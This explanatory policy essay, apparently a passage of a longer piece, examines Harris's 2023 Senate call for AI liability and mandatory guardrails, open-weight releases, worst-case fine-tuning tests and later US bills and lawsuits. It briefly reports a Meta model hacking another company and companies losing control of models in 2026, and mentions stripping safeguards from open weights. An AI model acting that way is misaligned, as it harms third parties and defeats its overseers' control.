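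Zuckerberg's argument had also changed. In 2023 he treated the approach of superintelligence as a reason to reconsider openness, but in 2026 he saw it as a reason to spread the technology more widely. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published with the release, calls it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power can keep AI safe. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying it would be a mistake to restrict open-source AI.

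The concern about concentrated power is reasonable, and Harris doesn't really answer it. A rule that let only a few companies hold powerful models would make those companies, or the government that supervised them, even more powerful. But spreading power helps only if defenders gain at least as much as attackers. That may be true in computer security, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a pathogen takes to spread.

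The essay's timing was also awkward, because it appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Meta still controlled the model when this happened. A similar failure would be harder to contain in a copy running on a stranger's computer, where Meta could neither notice the problem nor shut the model down.

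Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta has promised to give its independent board the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. How much this helps depends on what the criteria require. Testing a model with its safeguards in place reveals little about what people can do with the weights, so the board would need to see results for a version that someone had deliberately tried to make dangerous.

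OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly better than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights. Running the same test on Llama 2 could have given Meta's engineers and the senators much better evidence of its danger than either an anthrax recipe or a Google search.

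## Would liability and mandatory guardrails work, and has Congress adopted them?

Harris asked Congress for both liability and mandatory guardrails. The known outline of his statement does not specify which harms liability would cover, whether a careful developer would also be liable, or which requirements would be mandatory.

Harris was no more specific with reporters. He told Fox Business that the forum had not discussed particular agencies, and that a solution would not be "as simple as passing a law". He also said Musk was glad that the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration exist. Those agencies can keep an aircraft or a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. In 2023, no American law set a similar requirement for AI models.

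The best guide to the details is *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, which Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, published in 2024. It may differ from what he wrote for the Senate the year before. The framework covers the most capable general-purpose models, and systems of any size used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending, medical devices or elections. The harms it covers could include physical injury, discrimination and help with unlawful acts, although the Center admits that they need a clearer definition.

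Under the framework, developers would have to test these systems, reduce the risks they found and publish a data sheet describing the training data, intended uses and known dangers. The Commerce Department could ask a court to make them comply. Developers would not need the government's permission to release a model, so the framework is much milder than the aircraft and drug regulation Musk used as a comparison.

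### How liability changes a developer's choice

A company is liable for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care and someone was hurt as a result. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective products, combines elements of both.

Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that for several decades strict liability could apply to a badly designed product. In 1998 an influential guide for American judges changed the test to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. The Center's framework uses a similar test, which would hold a developer liable if the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of designing a safer product and any loss of usefulness.

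Suppose a $10 million precaution removes a 1 per cent chance of a $2 billion harm. It prevents an expected loss of $20 million (1 per cent of $2 billion), twice its cost. Skipping it saves a developer $10 million if the developer would never have to pay for the harm, but leaves the developer $10 million worse off on average if it would have to pay in full.

Negligence and strict liability both work here, because a court would probably think it unreasonable to skip a precaution that costs half the expected loss. They differ over risks that no known precaution can remove. Suppose there is a further 0.5 per cent chance of the same harm that nobody knows how to prevent, which adds $10 million to the expected loss, and the developer would earn $6 million from the release. Under negligence, the developer would release the model, since it has taken reasonable care and won't have to pay, but under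 strict liability it would not release it.

This makes strict liability attractive for the most dangerous systems, whose developers don't know how to make them completely safe. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) raised it for the gravest harms. But it could also deter useful models, because a developer pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit.

Neither rule works well if the developer cannot pay for the harm. A firm with only $500 million to lose faces an expected cost of 1 per cent of that, or $5 million, so it skips the $10 million precaution. The precaution is worth buying only if the firm has at least $1 billion to lose. Google could pay for a $2 billion harm. But a pandemic can cost trillions, which no AI company could cover, so liability is weakest for the catastrophes that worry Harris most.

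Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer that had to cover the whole $2 billion would charge at least $20 million more to a developer that skipped the precaution. But insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and they may refuse to cover the largest risks.

This is the main argument for binding rules that apply before release. A regulator can require the $10 million precaution whether or not the firm could pay for the damage. But the regulator has to know which precaution to require, and the developer usually knows its own model better. Liability leaves that choice to the developer. Harris asked for both liability and binding rules, which makes sense.

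The Center's framework combines guardrails with liability in a way that could weaken liability. A developer that meets the testing and reporting requirements is legally presumed to have acted reasonably, and an injured person has to prove otherwise. The tests must be at least as stringent as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, but that framework describes a process and sets no limit on acceptable risk. A company could follow the process, release a dangerous model and still have the presumption in its favor in court. The Center's framework also requires developers to reduce risks "to the extent possible", but judges would have to decide what that means.

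### Who answers for a modified open-weight model?

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a stranger removes the safeguards, and someone else uses the modified model to hurt people. The stranger and the attacker may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, so the victims will want to sue the company.

Under the Center's framework, a business that makes material changes to a model takes on a developer's responsibilities. This is reasonable for a firm that retrains a model to give medical advice and gets it wrong. But it could be hard on small firms, because the framework exempts small businesses that only deploy AI, and they lose that exemption if they make material changes.

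Freeing the original company from all liability would be a mistake. Arnold warned that this would create a perverse incentive to open-source, because a company with a risky model could end its responsibility for it by publishing the weights. The framework partly addresses this by extending a developer's duty of care to people who misuse its product in foreseeable ways. Removing safeguards is cheap enough that any developer publishing weights should expect someone to do it.

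A sensible division of liability would hold the original developer responsible for the dangerous abilities it published, and whoever modified the model responsible for what they added. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who attended the sixth forum, told Miller that most participants wanted liability to fall on whoever was best placed to avoid the harm. When a model's safeguards have been removed, the party best placed to avoid the harm is usually the original developer, before release. Under the Center's framework, developers are also expected to issue updates or recalls when they learn of a new danger, but these do little good once strangers have their own copies of the weights.

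This division would probably discourage some companies from publishing weights. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, would see that as a serious loss, and told Miller that blaming open source for future risks was a "red herring". The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) raised the idea of a safe harbour (protection from some liability) for open models that go through certification and testing. That seems a fair compromise if the testers also examine the model without its safeguards.

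### Small firms, incumbents and proof

Five days before the first forum, Chamber of Progress (2023), a technology industry group, wrote to Schumer about the needs of small AI businesses. A lawsuit that would barely affect Google could put a start-up out of business, even if the start-up won. The usual reply is to limit liability to the largest developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would cover only general-purpose AI models trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and capable of causing death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure. Start-ups, university researchers and ordinary software developers would not be liable.

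This largely answers the objection, but it would also have exempted Llama 2, the model Harris brought up at the forum. By a standard rule of thumb, training its largest version took a little under 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models.

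Another objection is that regulation helps the companies that are already ahead, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in revenue and a new competitor can't. This is a better argument against licensing than against liability, since a licence may cost every applicant about the same, while liability costs most for the firms that do the most harm. According to Miller, participants in the eighth forum quickly dismissed the theory that companies were using fears about AI to keep out competitors. But those participants included senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their agreement is weak evidence against the theory.

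Proving what caused the harm is a more serious problem. Under the Center's framework, an injured person would have to show that the AI product probably caused the injury. This may be feasible with a chatbot that records every conversation, but it is much harder when an attacker has used several tools, including an open-weight model running on a private computer. A company could then use Zuckerberg's reply to Harris about Llama 2 as a legal defence, arguing that the attacker would have found the same instructions online.

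In the earlier example, suppose victims could prove their case only 40 per cent of the time. The developer's expected cost would fall from $20 million to $8 million, and even a firm able to pay in full would skip the $10 million precaution. Congress could require developers to keep better records, or make them prove that their model was not to blame. The Center's presumption instead puts the burden of proof on victims when a company has followed the Center's rules.

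Another objection is that the law should not single out AI. In his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Daniel Castro, director of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, told the sixth forum that many of today's fears would fade, and that Congress should not impose liability on online services for using AI when nearly identical services face none. AEI, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that a job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm, and that special rules for algorithms could discourage employers from using a fairer tool.

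This is a strong objection to the part of the Center's framework that covers hiring, lending and housing, where discrimination law already applies. Public Knowledge likewise advised the sixth forum to check first whether existing liability rules covered the harm. The objection is weaker against Harris's main concern, because no ordinary service resembles a model that can help millions of strangers with hacking or biology.

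According to Miller, Castro argued that generative AI is like a search engine because both take a user's request and produce results based on other people's information. Castro therefore wanted Congress to extend Section 230, the law that protects online services from most liability for what others post, to generative AI. Arnold disagreed, arguing that a model creates new content and should not have this protection. Arnold seems right, because a search engine leads people to pages that someone else wrote, while a model can write new instructions and then help a user who gets stuck.

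### What Congress did next

Congress has not adopted either of Harris's proposals. The four senators who hosted the forums, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their roadmap in May 2024 and left liability largely to committees. They wrote that it was difficult to assign liability for products with different degrees of autonomy, and encouraged committees to consider whether developers, deployers and users needed new or clearer standards. On guardrails, they asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. They were far more definite about funding, calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development.

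In *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024), Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called the roadmap "pathetic" on discrimination, civil rights and harms from AI. That is harsh, but companies that opposed new liability had little to fear from the roadmap.

Some senators wanted liability before they heard from Harris. On 8 September 2023, five days before the forum, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for legislation that included licensing and legal responsibility for harm. Blumenthal was still promoting the outline at a hearing a year later, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta, also recommended liability at that hearing. The Center for Humane Technology says it was one of the earliest advocates of liability.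 There is no evidence that Harris's written statement led to any particular bill.

The courts acted sooner than Congress. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one and died by suicide. The Center for Humane Technology gave her lawyers expert advice. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including claims against Google, which had close ties to the company. *AI Product Liability* recounts that the court treated the app as a product under a strict liability claim.

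The ruling was important because companies had argued that software like this was a service, or protected speech. But it was an early decision by one trial judge, who limited it to defects in the app's design, not the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The parents of another teenager, who died in April 2025, have sued OpenAI for both strict liability and negligence, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*. These cases are much easier to bring than a case about an anonymous attacker would be, because they involve an identifiable user and a long record of conversations.

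In September 2025 Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, the federal bill closest to the Center's framework. Congress has not passed the bill, which would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. A business that substantially modified a system could also be liable. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents the bill as an answer to the uncertainty over whether AI counts as a product.

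The House also passed a budget bill with a moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, according to the campaign group Demand Progress (2025). The vote mattered for both of Harris's requests, because product liability is mostly state law and the states have also written the first binding rules for advanced models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws are mandatory guardrails of a sort, but they mostly require companies to explain their precautions and let them decide how safe a model has to be.

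Federal proposals became much stronger in 2026, after a summer in which several companies lost control of AI models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block dangerous releases, but would also override state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to adopt binding standards and mandatory independent audits without weakening the states' powers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

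*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

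The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining Harris's two requests. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against binding standards, both before the companies used the models internally and before they released them. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as hacking another company without being instructed to. It is less clear that this liability would cover cases like Harris's example at the forum, in which someone deliberately asks a model for help with a weapon.

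The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.
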